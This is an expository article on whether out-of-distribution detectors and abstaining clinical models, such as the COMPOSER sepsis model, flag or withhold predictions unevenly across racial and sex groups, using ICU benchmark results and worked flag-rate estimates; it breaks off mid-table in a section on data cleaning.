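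Unequal care is a good reason to distrust a base rate as a measure of what a group deserves, but a weak reason to force flag rates to be equal. How much it matters in practice depends on how the flag is used. If flagged records go to review, the clinic's patients need more flags until their records improve. If the model abstains on flagged records, these patients lose predictions because of how the clinic kept their records, and the hospital owes them a remedy. Weighing the patients again would lower both their base rate and their flag rate, whereas raising the threshold for Black patients would lower only the flag rate, and the model would then make predictions from incorrect body weights.

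## Intensive care tests that withheld a racial or sex group from training

The closest thing to a measurement of uneven flagging in intensive care comes from experiments designed to test whether a detector notices patients of a kind missing from its training data. Researchers withheld one group, trained the detector on everyone else, and scored new records from both. The result of this withheld-group test is an AUROC, and the researchers counted a high value as a success because the detector had recognised the withheld group. But when that group is defined by race or sex, the result is also a between-group AUROC, for which a value near 0.5 is reassuring.

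### The 2020 test on MIMIC-III and eICU

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran one of the earliest tests of this kind to leave out patients by race and sex. The design came from an earlier mortality study by Meijerink and Cinà with Michele Tonutti. The test used the 21,139 stays in the MIMIC-III subset described earlier and 38,072 eICU stays that met the same criteria. About 13% of the patients in each set died in hospital.

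The records held 14 routine measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure, blood glucose and the Glasgow coma scale. Ulmer and colleagues divided each patient's series into seven windows (the whole series, and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%) and computed six statistics for each: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements. This gave 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 features. The features excluded race, sex, age, height and weight, so a detector could pick up race or sex only through the patients' physiology or how often staff took the measurements.

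Most of the methods compared were neural networks that predicted death and used uncertainty in the prediction as a sign that the patient was unfamiliar. Some measured the confidence of a single network, and others measured the disagreement among several networks or several versions of one. Two methods, an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), modelled the records themselves. Probabilistic PCA describes the data by a few main directions of variation and gives a low probability to records that fit them badly.

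To confirm that each withheld group differed from the other patients, Ulmer and colleagues compared the two groups' averages on every feature and counted the statistically significant differences (p < 0.01).

| Group left out | Share of MIMIC-III stays | Features that differ | Share of eICU stays | Features that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 9.5% | 50.5% | 11.5% | 52.2% |
| White patients | 71.2% | 33.0% | 76.7% | 51.7% |
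| Women | 45.0% | 31.5% | 45.1% | 49.7% |
| Men | 55.0% | 29.9% | 54.9% | 49.7% |

Despite these differences, no method reliably detected any of the four groups. Nor did any method reliably detect patients with epilepsy, kidney failure or thyroid disorders, or planned or emergency admissions. The only group reliably detected was newborns in MIMIC-III, who differed from the adults on 70% of features.

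A detector can miss a group that differs on half the features, because a statistically significant difference can be tiny. With about 2,000 stays by Black patients and 19,000 by others, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between the groups' averages is enough to be significant. If a detector's score shifted by that amount, the between-group AUROC would be only about 0.52. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the withheld groups are scattered among the other patients rather than clustered together, and that which features differ may matter more than how many.

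They present the failure as a warning, since a model might give confident but poor predictions for a group it was never trained on. In their results, this danger varied widely between groups. For Black patients in MIMIC-III, seven of the eight prediction models predicted death with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, about the same as for patients in general. For newborns, most of the models scored below 0.4, worse than guessing. Withholding predictions would therefore have protected newborns but mostly deprived Black patients of useful predictions.

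The models' good ranking of Black patients doesn't show whether they would have overstated or understated those patients' risk. An AUROC for death measures how well a model ranks patients, not whether its predicted percentages are right. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) exchanged models among three Dutch hospitals. One hospital's model ranked another's heart surgery patients almost as well as the local model did, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.773, but it predicted an average risk of readmission or death of 8.5% when the true figure was 2.2%.

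### The 2023 benchmark

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. They tested seven detectors that model the records directly and 17 that attach to a network trained to predict death. They attached each of the 17 to three types of network, which, with the other seven, made 58 combinations.

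The researchers distinguish between far and near out-of-distribution patients. Far patients come from a different database, and many detectors identified them easily. An autoencoder trained on eICU detected MIMIC-IV patients with an AUROC of 0.965, and one trained on MIMIC-IV detected eICU patients with an AUROC of 0.998. Near patients come from the same database but differ in one attribute, such as ethnicity, sex, age or the unit that first admitted them. For the near tests, the researchers removed that attribute from the inputs.

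The table gives some of their results. The Mahalanobis score here measures the distance between the network's internal representation of a patient and those of the training patients.

| Detector | White patients as reference (eICU) | Black patients as reference (eICU) | Women as reference (eICU) | Women as reference (MIMIC-IV) | Heart unit as reference (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.794 |
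| Probabilistic PCA | 0.591 | 0.481 | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.751 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.611 | 0.483 | 0.486 | 0.482 | 0.318 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.560 | 0.502 | 0.531 | 0.506 | 0.735 |
| Mahalanobis, plain network | 0.568 | 0.454 | 0.488 | 0.515 | 0.680 |
| Confidence, plain network | 0.471 | 0.568 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.660 |
| Confidence, transformer | 0.484 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.464 | 0.776 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe the eICU results for ethnicity and age as almost random, and conclude that detecting near out-of-distribution patients is still an open problem. Detection was much easier when patients differed by unit of first admission. With patients from the cardiac vascular unit as the reference, a variational autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.797. Treatment can be an even stronger signal in an intensive care record, and race and sex are faint by comparison. In the Amsterdam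 data of Zadorozhny and colleagues, a normalizing flow recognised patients on drugs that support the heart and blood pressure with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

For sex, this partly results from how the researchers built the records. The eICU version included height and weight, which differ clearly between men and women. But the 14 measurements again produced 588 columns, and height, as just one of them, has little effect on most detectors. A detector with a dozen inputs, including height, could separate the sexes far better.

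Azizmalayeri and colleagues split only eICU by ethnicity, so their figures on race come from one database. Women were always the reference group in the sex tests, so no detector scored women after training only on men. Azizmalayeri's and Ulmer's teams prepared eICU with the same published software pipeline, but their sets of patients were rather different: 6.8% of patients in the later study's cohort died, compared with 12.5% in the earlier one's.

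### From AUROCs to flag rates

The detectors were "almost random" at picking out individual patients, but they could still flag the two groups at different rates. The right-hand column below shows flag rates calculated with a threshold that flags 5% of White patients, assuming, as before, that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not report flag rates at such a threshold.

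| Detector | Reported AUROC, White patients as reference | Calculated flag rate for other ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 0.611 | 10.6% |
| Probabilistic PCA | 0.591 | 9.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.551 | 7.2% |
| Confidence, plain network | 0.471 | 4.0% |

A detector that barely recognises the missing group could therefore flag its members twice as often as White patients. At a stricter threshold that flags 1% of White patients, the normalizing flow would flag 2.7% of the others. The plain network's confidence has a value below 0.5, so a hospital that relied on it would flag other ethnic groups slightly less often than White patients. The choice of detector therefore affects both the size of the gap and which group is flagged more often.

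Another set of results partly tests the assumption that scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Azizmalayeri and colleagues lowered each detector's threshold until it flagged 95% of the missing group, then measured the share of White patients it also flagged. The assumption predicts 89.4% for the normalizing flow, 90.6% for probabilistic PCA and 92.8% for the autoencoder, close to the reported 89.6%, 91.5% and 93.3%. However, these results test only the bottom of the score range, where a threshold flags nearly everyone. Flags in practice depend on the top of the range, where the assumption may not hold. The assumption also fits confidence scores less well. With Black patients as the reference, it predicts 92.0% for the plain network, but the reported figure is 94.0%.

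The same calculation for sex gives smaller gaps with no consistent direction. A threshold on the transformer's confidence that flags 5% of women would flag 7.2% of men in eICU but 3.8% of men in MIMIC-IV. The autoencoder and probabilistic PCA would flag men and women at almost the same rate in both databases.

A larger gap between the sexes could arise indirectly if the share of men differs between hospital units. An AUROC of 0.797 implies that a detector trained only on the heart unit would flag 32% of patients from other units if it flagged 5% of heart unit patients. Suppose a hospital used it on equal numbers of patients from the heart unit and from other units, and that men made up 65% of the first group and 52% of the second. It would flag about 21% of women and 17% of men, even if it flagged men and women at the same rate within each unit.

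### Being missing and being different

These flag rates come from detectors trained without any records from the withheld group. A hospital's own detector has usually been trained on patients of every race, even if not in equal numbers. Applying the results to that detector requires knowing how much of the gap comes from leaving the group out of training and how much would remain if the group were included.

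Even when the autoencoder had learned only from Black patients, it tended to rate new Black patients as slightly more atypical than everyone else. It scored 0.474 with Black patients as the reference and 0.551 with White patients as the reference. This suggests that absence from training was not the main cause. If it were, whichever group was missing would look more atypical, and both values would be above 0.5.

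A rough calculation can separate the two causes. Let u be how much absence from training raises a group's scores, in standard deviations, and g be how much higher minority patients score than White patients regardless of who is in the training data. The test with White patients as the reference measures u + g, and the reversed test measures u − g.

| | u + g | u − g | u (absence) | g (lasting difference) |
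|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.18 | −0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

If every group were included in training, only g would remain. If 5% of White patients were flagged, the autoencoder would then flag about 6.6% of minority patients and the normalizing flow about 7.8%, compared with 7.2% and 10.6% when the minority group was left out of training. These figures suggest that including every group would reduce the gap but not eliminate it.

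The estimate is fragile because the two tests compare different groups. One compares White patients with all other groups together, and the other compares Black patients with a mostly White remainder. The detectors in the reversed test also had far fewer patients to learn from. A direct test would score the same Black patients with two detectors, one trained with other Black patients' records and one trained without them. Neither team made that comparison.

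Confidence scores show the opposite pattern. On the plain network, White patients tended to look more atypical in both tests, whether or not they were the reference group. This is probably because confidence depends more on predicted risk of death than on how well the training data represented a patient. Only 6.8% of the eICU patients died, so a model puts nearly everyone's risk below 50%. Its confidence is then 100% minus that risk, so the patients with the highest predicted risk get the least confident predictions. A group with a higher average risk will get more flags even if the model was trained on thousands of similar patients. If White patients in eICU had somewhat higher predicted risks, perhaps because they were older, that alone would produce the result.

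### Patients the tests merged or dropped

In the test with White patients as the reference, the group withheld from training contained everyone else. In eICU as a whole, fewer than half of those patients are Black, and the rest include Hispanic, Asian and Native American patients and people whose ethnicity is "other" or unknown. An AUROC of 0.611 could mean that all these groups score moderately higher, or that one of them scores much higher and the others do not. Patients without a clear label are a particular concern, because in MIMIC-III the "other" category contained unusually sick people.

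Differences between hospitals are another possible explanation. The hospitals in eICU differ in what they record, and minority patients are unlikely to be spread evenly among them. Both studies found that some detectors can distinguish whole databases, so these methods respond strongly to how an institution keeps its records. A detector trained mainly on hospitals with mostly White patients might give high scores to records from other hospitals, regardless of the patient's race. Comparing patients within the same hospital would separate this effect from race. The cause makes no difference to a patient who loses a prediction, but it affects the remedy, because a hospital could standardise how it records measurements.

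Missing data could hide a disparity. Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed every patient who lacked a value for any feature they used. If some racial groups have incomplete records more often, this step removes more of their members and keeps the best-documented ones, who probably look the most typical. A detector in clinical use has to score every admitted patient, including those with incomplete records. Ulmer and colleagues kept incomplete records and filled the gaps with average values. Both methods could make the groups seem more alike than they would if the detector used missing values as information. But a detector that also fills gaps with averages would behave much as Ulmer and colleagues' did.

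Dam and colleagues did not withhold any demographic group from training. They trained a separate autoencoder on each of three Dutch hospitals' own patients, 44,837 people in all. The hospitals differed mainly in heart surgery, which one of them did not perform. On a common set of patients, the scores from that hospital's autoencoder had a correlation of 0.48 with those from another hospital's. Without the heart surgery patients, the correlation was 0.87. All the prediction models did worse on patients whose scores were above the 99th percentile, so the most extreme flags did identify people for whom predictions were less reliable. About two thirds of the patients were men, but the study focused its comparisons on hospitals and types of surgery. Flags could be counted by sex from the same data, since sex was missing for fewer than 1% of patients.

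### What has changed since 2023

Newer detectors have hardly improved at flagging patients from an ethnic group withheld from training. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) used the same eICU tests for a detector based on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. In these networks, each connection learns its own curve, and training changes the curve only near values that occur in the training data. The detector compares a trained network with an untrained copy. If both respond to a record in much the same way, training barely changed the curves near that record's values, so the record is probably unfamiliar.

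With White patients as the reference, the new detector scored 0.614. The best earlier method on the same type of transformer scored 0.585, a difference that was not statistically significant. The new score is also not a real improvement on the 0.611 that the normalizing flow reached in 2023. On age, the new detector scored 0.505.

Even a real improvement in AUC from 0.585 to 0.614 might not have benefited patients from ethnic minorities. Under the normal assumption, it would raise their calculated flag rate from 9.0% to 10.8% when 5% of White patients are flagged. A benchmark that treats ethnicity as something to detect rewards developers for widening this gap. Rewarding this makes sense only if the prediction model is unreliable for the group withheld from training, and the mortality results for Black patients in MIMIC-III give little sign of that.

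Other work has tackled overconfidence, which made some detectors in the benchmark far worse than guessing. The plain network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.134 for telling eICU patients from the MIMIC-IV patients it was trained on, meaning that its confidence was usually higher for the eICU patients. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024) explain in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* that, in common types of network, confidence can approach 100% as a single input grows without limit. Their correction raises the atypicality score when the network's second-to-last layer contains unusually large values. Across five datasets, it improved the AUROC of the simplest confidence score by an average of 45.6% on records with one artificially inflated value.

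The correction should help catch typing errors and faulty sensors. It will probably have little effect on differences between racial groups, because it stays close to zero for records whose internal values are in the normal range. If minority patients are scattered among the others, as Ulmer and colleagues suggest, most of their records will be in that range.

The problem the benchmark identified remains. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, a doctoral thesis (Azizmalayeri, 2026), concludes that current methods find obvious cases but struggle with subtler shifts. It also reports that predictions were less accurate for out-of-distribution patients in two applications, comparing the quality of intensive care units and predicting falls. The detector's standard, rather than race, determined which patients counted as unusual, so the result supports flagging unfamiliar records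 in general but gives no reason to treat a racial group as unfamiliar.

A larger change is in what researchers think a detector should do with a new group. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) consider a model that moves from one population to another. If it will serve only patients like those it was developed on, poor predictions for unusual patients may matter less, particularly if a detector catches them. If it will serve the new population, it is meant for the unusual patients too. The researchers therefore use an autoencoder to group patients by their similarity to the original data and measure the model's accuracy in each group, which can lead to retraining. Among Dutch patients who had received a new heart valve through a catheter, they found that acceptable overall accuracy sometimes hid poor results for a subgroup.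 Applied to race, this approach would test whether the model works for Black patients rather than whether a detector recognises them.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, go further and count flagging a new group as an error. They work with general data tables, not hospital records, and with models that predict by comparing each new row with a set of labelled examples. The rows belong to groups such as people, courses or periods of time. They think a good detector should accept a familiar kind of case from a new group and reject only new kinds of case. They note that earlier medical tests treated a new group of patients as out-of-distribution.

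Of the 14 detectors tested with a fixed set of examples, 13 gave higher scores to ordinary rows from new groups than to ordinary rows from familiar ones. This is clearer evidence of the effect of leaving a group out than the hospital tests offer, because the new and familiar groups were of the same kind. But the effect is probably weaker for race. Rows from one person are very similar, so leaving that person out removes nearly all the similar examples. Patients of one race vary almost as much as patients in general, so leaving out one race still leaves many people with similar records.

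Wu and colleagues' remedy is to leave each set of groups out of the examples in turn, score its rows against the rest, and use those scores to decide what is normal for a new group. Across 14 tables, the resulting detector separated new kinds of case from ordinary rows of new groups with an average AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.744 for a nearest-neighbour method tuned to be as insensitive as possible to new groups. A hospital could adapt this by leaving out one racial group at a time, although Wu and colleagues have not tested it on race. The hospital would need enough patients in each group to estimate the highest scores.

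## A sepsis model that declines to predict for unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, has a built-in detector for unfamiliar patient records. Nurses in two emergency departments have worked with the model's alerts, whereas the detectors tested on MIMIC and eICU had no effect on anyone's care. Sepsis is a harmful response to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Because earlier treatment works better, COMPOSER is designed to identify patients 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect sepsis, and it updates its risk estimate every hour. If the detector classifies a record as too unfamiliar, COMPOSER gives no estimate and labels that hour "indeterminate".

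### How a record becomes indeterminate

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe COMPOSER's three modules in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. The modules use 40 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, age and sex, but not race.

The first module gives old measurements less weight. It rescales each value so that zero is the average, then multiplies it by

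f = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α²δ/24)))

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number that the model learns for each variable. A fresh value has a weight of 1. If α is 1, a day-old value has a weight of 0.54, and the weight keeps falling towards zero. An abnormal result therefore drifts towards the average as it ages. A small neural network then compresses the record.

The second module compares the compressed record with two conformal sets of stored training examples, one of hours from septic patients and the other of hours from non-septic patients. For each set, the module calculates a p-value, the share of stored examples that are at least as atypical as the new record. If 30 of 1,000 examples were at least that atypical, the p-value would be 0.03. The record passes if either p-value is above 0.05 and is indeterminate if neither is. The third module, another small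 network, estimates the risk of sepsis for the records that pass.

Having two sets protects septic patients, a small minority whose records might look atypical in a single pooled set.

The developers limited how much data an example in the sets could lack and how wrong the model's prediction for it could be, choosing the limits that worked best for detecting sepsis. For COMPOSER, a typical record therefore has fairly complete data and a good prediction. If one racial group has more gaps in its records, or less accurate predictions, fewer of its members will enter the sets, and new patients from that group may fit them less well. This is plausible because Black patients in Boston received fewer laboratory tests, but Shashikumar and colleagues did not check whether it happens.

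### How often COMPOSER withholds a prediction

The study covered 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments at UC San Diego and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The researchers trained the model on San Diego patients, then tested it on other San Diego patients, including some from a later period, and on Emory patients. Across more than 6 million hourly predictions, the model labeled about 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours indeterminate. The rates were higher in intensive care.

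| | Non-septic hours | Septic hours |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

These figures are shares of hours, and a patient whose record is indeterminate one hour may get a prediction the next. In the median cohort, only 1.1% of septic patients had no prediction during any of the hours counted as septic.

COMPOSER raised far fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network with the same number of inputs. In Emory's intensive care units, it raised 0.043 per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for the ordinary network. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one an hour instead of about six. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to abstention, but abstention probably did not cause all of it. COMPOSER raised about 25 fewer false alarms per 100 patient-hours and withheld about a quarter of its predictions for non-septic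 hours, so abstention could explain the whole reduction only if nearly every withheld prediction would have been a false alarm. The lower weight COMPOSER gives to old measurements may also have helped.

The main text of the paper gives no indeterminate rates by race, ethnicity or sex. The developers suggest that hospitals track the overall rate weekly or monthly to tell when the model needs updating. A hospital that did so could calculate the rate for each group from the same data.

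### What happened when nurses used it

UC San Diego switched on the alerts in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the two years before with 1,152 from the five months after. In the later period, 9.5% of patients died in hospital, whereas a statistical model predicted 11.4% without the alerts, a difference of about 22 deaths. Staff also completed the recommended set of tests and treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%.

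*Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the study, points out that few sepsis models have been evaluated on patient outcomes. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in deaths runs from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The death rate before the alerts was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, a "safety net" hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. UC San Diego disclosed that four of the researchers co-founded a company that is commercialising decision-support tools.

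About 42% of the septic patients were women, 10% were Black, 9% were Asian and 28% were Hispanic. Boussina and colleagues do not report how often COMPOSER returned an indeterminate result, overall or by group. They compared having alerts with not having them, so their results can't show whether abstention itself helped. That would require comparing COMPOSER with a version that always gives a prediction.

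*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that looks for more information in some uncertain cases. When the risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. On past patients, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of septic patients detected hardly changed. Results were similar when the researchers ran the system on new patients without showing nurses the alerts. But the system still uses the conformal sets, and the language model helps only patients who have a score. The paper's main text gives no results by race or sex.

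### What a 5% guarantee leaves out

Conformal methods are attractive because they have a mathematical guarantee. If a new record and the stored examples are all random draws from the same population, the new record is equally likely to take any place when they are ranked by atypicality. Its chance of being among the most atypical 5% is therefore about 5%. This holds for any measure of atypicality, even a poor one.

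This guarantee does not hold for COMPOSER's patients in general, because its sets are not random samples. If they were, it would reject at most about 5% of septic and 5% of non-septic hours, since a record has to fit only one set. The actual rejection rates are far higher, even for San Diego patients from the same period as the training data.

Even a valid guarantee applies only to the average over all patients. If a detector rejects 5% of patients overall but 12% of a group that makes up a tenth of them, it rejects about 4.2% of everyone else. The smaller group is nearly three times as likely to go without a prediction, and the guarantee still holds. In the extreme case, a detector could reject every member of a group that makes up 5% of patients and nobody else. Asian patients and Pacific Islanders together are close to that size in MIMIC-IV, at 4.7% of patients.

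The standard remedy is to calibrate within each group. The detector ranks a Black patient's record only against other Black patients' records, and does the same for every other group, so it rejects about 5% of each. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method, but its groups are patients who survived and patients who died. The model calculates one p-value for survival and one for death for each patient, and rules out any outcome whose p-value is too low. With p-values of 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death, it predicts survival at 85% confidence. At 95% confidence it can't rule out either outcome, so it sends the case to a clinician.

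At 90% confidence, the model sent 29.4% of MIMIC-IV patients and 38.6% of eICU patients for review. Wrong predictions fell from 34.6% to 10.5% of all MIMIC-IV cases and from 43.8% to 11.8% of all eICU cases. The lower rates slightly understate how often the model's predictions are wrong, because the totals include cases sent for review. Among patients who got a definite prediction, the model was wrong for about 15% in MIMIC-IV and 19% in eICU.

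Calibrating by race as well as outcome would need much more data. Yang and colleagues set aside 3,349 MIMIC-IV patients for calibration. If those patients had the same make-up as the full set of 20,933, the numbers in each group would be roughly as follows.

| Group | Calibration patients | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2,257 | 341 |
| Black | 329 | 50 |
| Asian | 97 | 16 |
| Women, all races | 1,394 | 243 |

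The usual formula for a p-value counts the new record along with the stored ones, so with 16 stored deaths the lowest possible p-value is 1/17, or 0.059. At 95% confidence, the model could never rule out death for an Asian patient, and so could never clearly predict survival. At 90% confidence it could rule out death, but the threshold would depend on a single patient, the most atypical of the 16. Calibration by sex would be much easier.

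Larger groups have the same problem, but it is milder. With 99 calibration records, a threshold meant to reject 5% of a group has about a two-in-three chance of rejecting between 3% and 7% of its future patients. With 1,000 records, that range narrows to 4.3–5.7%.

Another objection concerns the use of race itself. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes growing scrutiny of race as an input to clinical models, because of mounting evidence that it can introduce or worsen health inequities. With separate thresholds, two patients with otherwise identical records could get different results because a clerk entered a different race for each. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* holds that ethnic origin should not influence whether people get what they are due. But it also holds that a model should perform similarly for different types of patients,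 and a common threshold can deny predictions to one group three times as often as to the rest. Using race to set a threshold also has a smaller effect than using it in a risk formula, because it changes whether a patient gets an estimate but not the estimate.

Because a new patient's sepsis status is unknown, COMPOSER compares the record with both sets and accepts a match with either. As a compromise, a hospital could apply the same rule to race, keeping one set for each racial group and accepting a record that fits any of them. If each set were a random sample of its group, the detector would reject no more than about 5% of any group, because a record that fits its own group's set always passes. The hospital would need race labels to build the sets but not to assess a new patient. However, the detector would let through more errors, such as mistyped weights, and rejection rates could still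 differ between groups, up to that 5% limit. This argument is mathematical, and a clinical test would be needed to measure how many errors get through.

### Abstaining when the model is unsure

COMPOSER withholds predictions for unfamiliar records, but many other systems withhold them when the model is unsure of the outcome. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, call these novelty rejection and ambiguity rejection. Most research on fairness in abstention concerns ambiguity rejection, and most of it isn't clinical.

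A general machine-learning study by Jones and colleagues, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), found that abstaining on uncertain cases usually improves average accuracy but can widen the gap between groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong predictions | 100 | 200 |
| Predictions withheld as uncertain | 200 | 200 |
| Withheld predictions that were wrong | 80 | 20 |
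| Error rate before abstention | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate among remaining predictions | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The overall error rate falls from 15% to 12.5%, but all the improvement is in group A. The model is confident in most of its mistakes about group B, so abstention removes mainly correct predictions for that group and leaves it worse off. An audit of flag rates alone would miss this because the abstention rate is 20% in both groups.

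Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well if the model is equally accurate for every group before abstaining. To achieve this, they used group distributionally robust optimization, a training method that concentrates on the group with the worst results. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) covers their work and describes the method. The finding suggests that developers should reduce differences in accuracy before adding abstention.

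Abstention rates can also be unequal because small groups provide less evidence. O'Neill and Costello (2026) explain this in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* with a standard statistical estimate, (K + 1)/(N + 2), for the probability of an outcome seen in K of N people. The estimate is 20% if none of three people had the outcome, but about 1% if none of 100 did. A model that uses this estimate therefore makes less certain predictions for the smaller group, although the observed rate is zero in both.

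O'Neill and Costello sorted the people in Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, into cells of people with identical values on every variable. Of the non-white people, 37% were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people. They conclude that a confidence threshold will abstain most often on minorities. The cell sizes support this but don't measure abstention, and a model that pools information across cells, as most do, may be confident about people in small cells, sometimes wrongly.

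Their own classifier abstains only when the evidence rules out both "yes" and "no". For example, if exactly 50 of 100 identical people have an outcome, giving all of them the same answer would be wrong for half. For small cells, the classifier relies on the larger groups they belong to, which should reduce abstention on minorities. But the abstention rule suits medicine poorly, because a doctor needs to know that a patient has a 50% risk of sepsis, even though the classifier can't give a definite answer.

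Another drawback of abstaining on uncertainty is that, for rare conditions, it mainly affects the patients with the highest predicted risk, as with the confidence scores in eICU. A group with more sepsis would therefore lose more predictions, and lose them when they were most needed. COMPOSER avoids this pattern, since its detector withholds predictions for septic hours about half as often as for non-septic ones.

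Lenders and colleagues designed a classifier that abstains when a prediction looks unfair, as well as when it is uncertain. It first searches for subgroups that get worse predictions than others with the same qualifications. In one of their examples, the model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of others with one. For a person in such a subgroup, the classifier compares the outcomes of the most similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group, such as white men. If the difference is large, it treats the prediction as unfair.

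The classifier sends an unfair prediction to a human reviewer with an explanation if the model's confidence was high, and reverses the prediction if confidence was low. Lenders and colleagues report smaller differences between groups among the predictions that are not sent to reviewers. Whether the whole process is fairer depends on what reviewers do with the predictions they receive. Reversing predictions would be dangerous in sepsis care, where a difference between groups may reflect a real difference in risk. The explanations are worth adopting, though, because a nurse who knows why the software withheld a prediction can check whether the reason is sound.

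Checking abstention by race is hard in practice, as an example from health insurance shows. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) is a company's audit of its own software, which helps decide whether an insurer should approve a treatment in advance. Among other errors, the audit counts unnecessary escalations, in which the software passes a case to a person without needing to. Of the 7,166 cases audited, sex was missing for 9.2%, but race was missing for 86.9%, which left 757 White and 164 non-White patients. If 5% of cases were unnecessary escalations, only about eight would involve a patient recorded as non-White.

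### Does a withheld prediction harm the patient?

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, make a legal case against withholding uncertain predictions. They consider lending and the risk of reoffending under British law, not medicine. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Models are often less certain about under-represented groups.
2. A common uncertainty threshold therefore withholds more predictions about those groups.
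3. People without a prediction go through a different process, which may be slower and depends more on the individual official.
4. This is a disadvantage, even if the final decision is the same.
5. Showing the prediction with a warning would be less restrictive, so withholding it is harder to justify under the Equality Act 2010.

The third step is weaker in a hospital, because nurses and doctors look after every patient and a missing sepsis score doesn't move anyone to a slower queue. The fifth step depends on whether the prediction is useful enough to show. When a model's uncertainty reflects a patient's uncertain outlook, its estimate may still be accurate, and showing it with a warning is better than withholding it. But the estimate may be worthless if the record is unlike anything in the training data. For newborns in MIMIC-III, models trained on adults predicted death worse than guessing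 would, and such a number could mislead a busy clinician even with a warning beside it. Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that people often rely too much on a model's advice, and that it is uncertain whether warnings improve decisions.

One of COMPOSER's developers told Physician's Weekly that an indeterminate result is like a doctor saying "I'm not sure" and waiting for more data. The comparison is imperfect because colleagues can hear a doctor's doubt and respond to it. In the San Diego emergency departments, nurses got an alert only when the risk score passed a threshold, so indeterminate and low-risk results both produced no alert. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat the two differently. They suggest sorting indeterminate results by cause and recommending a response to each, such as more laboratory tests when too many values are missing.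 Patients in a group that gets fewer tests than it needs would then get better care when the model declines to predict.

Without such a response, an indeterminate result may spare a patient without sepsis the unnecessary tests and antibiotics that can follow a false alarm, but it may delay treatment for a patient who has sepsis. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a report on a different product, states that each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%. A group with more indeterminate results would probably have fewer false alarms and more late treatment.

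The San Diego figures allow a rough estimate of the harm to septic patients. Suppose 3.3% of septic patients in one group got no prediction, three times the usual 1.1%. If each of the extra 2.2% missed the average benefit of the alerts, a 1.9-point reduction in the risk of death, the group would have about four more deaths per 10,000 septic patients. The estimate leaves out patients whose alert was late rather than absent. It would also be too low if clinicians tend to overlook the patients who get no prediction, and too high if the model's predictions for those patients would have been wrong. To find out, a hospital could calculate the withheld scores without showing them to staff and compare them with patients' outcomes in each group.

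## Records flagged or excluded during data cleaning

Before training a clinical model, developers look for values that seem wrong, replace them or delete whole records, and exclude patients who lack a required measurement. Researchers have compared flag rates by sex and race more directly for data cleaning than for bedside detectors, though mostly with data from outside medicine.

### How often common error detectors flag each group

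Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, ran five error detectors on five public datasets and compared the share of each group's records that were flagged. They used the data as published, without adding artificial measurement errors as simulations do.

| Dataset | Subject | Records | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
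| adult | Income, from census data | 48,844 | Sex, race |
| folk | Income, from Californian census data | 378,817 | Sex, race |
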